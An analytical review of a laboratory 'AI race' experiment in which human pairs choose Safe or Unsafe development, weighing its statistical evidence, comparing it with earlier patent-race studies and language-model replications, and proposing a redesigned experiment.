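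The rules may partly explain this result. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize, and the risk of a setback is only 10 per cent even under the highest cap. The cap matters much more to a player who chooses Unsafe in every round.

The other preregistered hypotheses concerned attitudes to risk. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play. A single choice is a crude measure of risk attitudes, so this null result is weaker evidence than the result on the caps.

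Players chose Unsafe more often under the 10 per cent cap, 64 per cent of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that treatment after seeing the earlier results, and ran it from November 2024, after finishing the other two. South Africans made up 69 per cent of its players, compared with 23 per cent under the 60 per cent cap. When the regressions controlled for nationality and other characteristics, and allowed for players in a pair affecting each other, the difference was not statistically significant.

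Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up they co-wrote, reports that the model's standard settings predict Unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 per cent under the three caps. The model came closer to the real figures only when Fernández Domingos and Han made players less responsive to payoffs and more likely to switch strategies at random. Because they made these adjustments after the fact, the closer match adds little support.

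### Reacting to the opponent

The strongest positive result is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This result is exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for it after seeing the data. It comes from 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round on. In a regression without interactions between the variables, the effect would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 70 per cent. In the two fullest regressions, the p-values are 0.001 and 0.002, small enough to remain significant after a correction for 20 separate tests.

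But the opponent's previous move was not random, so this may not be a reaction. As with the two labs in the equations, the influence may run the other way. If one player in each pair ignores the opponent, the other copies the first, and some pairs choose Unsafe more often than others, the first will still seem to react to the second.

The fullest regression removes some of this problem by controlling for each player's own first and latest moves. In the regression they had preregistered for testing attitudes to risk, Fernández Domingos and Han instead allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, and the opponent's effect shrank by about half, with a p-value of 0.057. This could overcorrect, because if Unsafe play spreads from one player to the other, it will raise the pair's general level.

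The second round offers a cleaner test, which could use the existing data. Players made their first moves before they knew anything about their opponents, and they were told in the instructions that the matching was random. Comparing players' second-round choices after an opponent's Safe or Unsafe first move would therefore show a real reaction. It would not show whether players were reacting to the choice itself or to the half step an opponent gains by choosing Unsafe.

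### Ahead or behind

The title of the experiment refers to a position effect, but the evidence for it is weaker. In one of the fullest regressions, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048. When the regression leaves out the player's first move, the p-value is 0.113. Both figures apply only when the two players have just chosen Safe, which was the case in a minority of rounds. Adding up the coefficients of the first regression gives the estimates for the other cases:

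| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe with a one-step lead, if it would be 50% when level |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 43% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent Unsafe | 48% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent Safe | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 55% |

After a round in which both players chose Unsafe, the player who was ahead was slightly more likely to choose it again. In a regression that estimates one average effect, the estimate for being ahead is also small and positive, but not statistically significant. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore much stronger than these data support.

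The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's habits. A lead in this game is half the difference between the two players' numbers of Unsafe choices, so people who like choosing Unsafe tend to be ahead. Pham and colleagues had the same problem when language models played the game in groups of three to five. Without special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last, probably because the runs that chose Unsafe most had taken the lead. Pham and colleagues also reanalysed the human data and got almost exactly the original coefficients, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't replicate the experiment with new players.

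### Earlier race experiments

In earlier experiments, players usually chose how much to invest, and being behind often made them invest less. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) predicted that a leader tries harder than a follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested that model and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind.

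Later results fit the theory better. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gave some of their 94 participants a head start. On an effort scale from 0 to 2, players in the longer races averaged 1.65 when tied, 1.47 when leading and 0.84 when behind. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, found that most versions of the game tended towards a leader whom nobody could dislodge. Sheremeta's (2018) survey of the field, *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that experiments generally support a discouragement effect, in which competitors with a poor chance of winning try less.

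This seems to conflict with the idea that falling behind leads to *Unsafe* play, and with Lerner's finding that trailing disk-drive makers innovated more. But investing costs money, so a player who has given up saves money by doing nothing. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, such a player should instead choose *Unsafe*, because it pays 1.4 units more per round and losers can't suffer a setback. *Unsafe* play by someone who is behind may therefore reflect resignation rather than determination to catch up.

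Under the 90 per cent cap, a player can even do better by staying behind. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player who also always chooses Unsafe has an expected payoff of 6.8 units. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, never risks a setback and gets 16.6 units.

### Adding a condition without a race

Every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so the experiment cannot compare racing with not racing. Players might often have chosen Unsafe just because it paid more each round. Under the 10 per cent cap, even a player certain to win a nine-round race against a Safe opponent would expect about 109 units whether they always chose Safe or always chose Unsafe.

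*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that varied competition directly. Pairs of players invested in moving up a technological ladder, and the leader earned 200 points per period. Tied players split the 200 points in one condition and got nothing in the other, which gave them more reason to pull ahead. Under this stronger competition, tied players invested 35 per cent more in long games and 28 per cent more in short ones. Players who were behind invested less. Aghion and colleagues assigned starting positions at random and analysed only first-round investments, because later positions depend partly on earlier choices. This is good evidence that competition can cause a speed response, at least between equals. The experiment did not test whether competition also leads players to skip safety precautions, because they had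 none to skip.

A repaired version of the AI race experiment could use this approach. The researcher would randomly assign half the pairs to a race for 100 units and give each player in the other pairs 50 units, however many steps they took. In both conditions, players would earn 1 unit per round for choosing Safe and 2.4 for choosing Unsafe, whatever the other player chose, and both players would face the risk of a setback. With a 60 per cent cap and nine rounds, a first Unsafe choice in the condition without a race would earn an extra 1.4 units but add about 4 units to expected losses. If players chose Unsafe more often in the race, the difference would measure the safety response.

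To measure how players react to an opponent's move, a researcher could have a computer choose everyone's first move by coin toss, with the players' knowledge, and then give some players a random head start. Some players would then face an Unsafe opponent while level or ahead, and others a Safe opponent while behind, which would separate the effect of the opponent's move from that of the player's position. But people may not resent a move that a computer chose. The researcher could instead ask participants what they would do after each possible move by a human opponent, before revealing the actual move.

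The main outcome should be the first free choice, because later choices depend on earlier events in the game. The researcher would need about 770 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in Unsafe choices from 50 to 60 per cent. Paying them at the original rates, at most £7 each, would cost less than £5,500. The researcher should also preregister a single regression for each question, so that nobody has to choose afterwards between regressions with p-values of 0.048 and 0.113.

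### What the laboratory leaves out

Even a perfect version of the experiment would test only how people play this game. The prize of 100 units was worth £2. Participants were 28 years old on average and had two minutes for each decision, while a developer's decision to launch a model can involve hundreds of people and take months. Companies also have safety staff who can object, and lawyers and investors who may push in either direction. If players react to a rival for £2, rivalry can influence choices even when little is at stake, but that would not show how large the effect is in a company with billions of dollars at risk.

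Even with larger payments, a setback in the experiment would hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model hurts everyone. Shared harm could make players more careful, or it could convince them that caution is pointless because their opponent will cause the disaster anyway. A researcher could test which effect is stronger by making one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings.

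Language models are cheap but poor substitutes for human participants. Pham and colleagues compared seven models with the human players. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of choosing Unsafe ranged from 17 to 83 per cent, against 56 per cent for humans. In a separate test, a small model correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules but only 37 per cent of questions about the current state of the game.

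The players also knew more about their rivals than AI developers do. After every round, they saw their opponent's choice, progress and accumulated risk. The experiment's strongest exploratory result, the reaction to an opponent's Unsafe move, depends on seeing that move, and developers can seldom see how carefully their rivals test. To reproduce that uncertainty, a researcher would have to hide each player's choice and add randomness to their progress, because otherwise an advance of 1.5 steps would reveal the choice.
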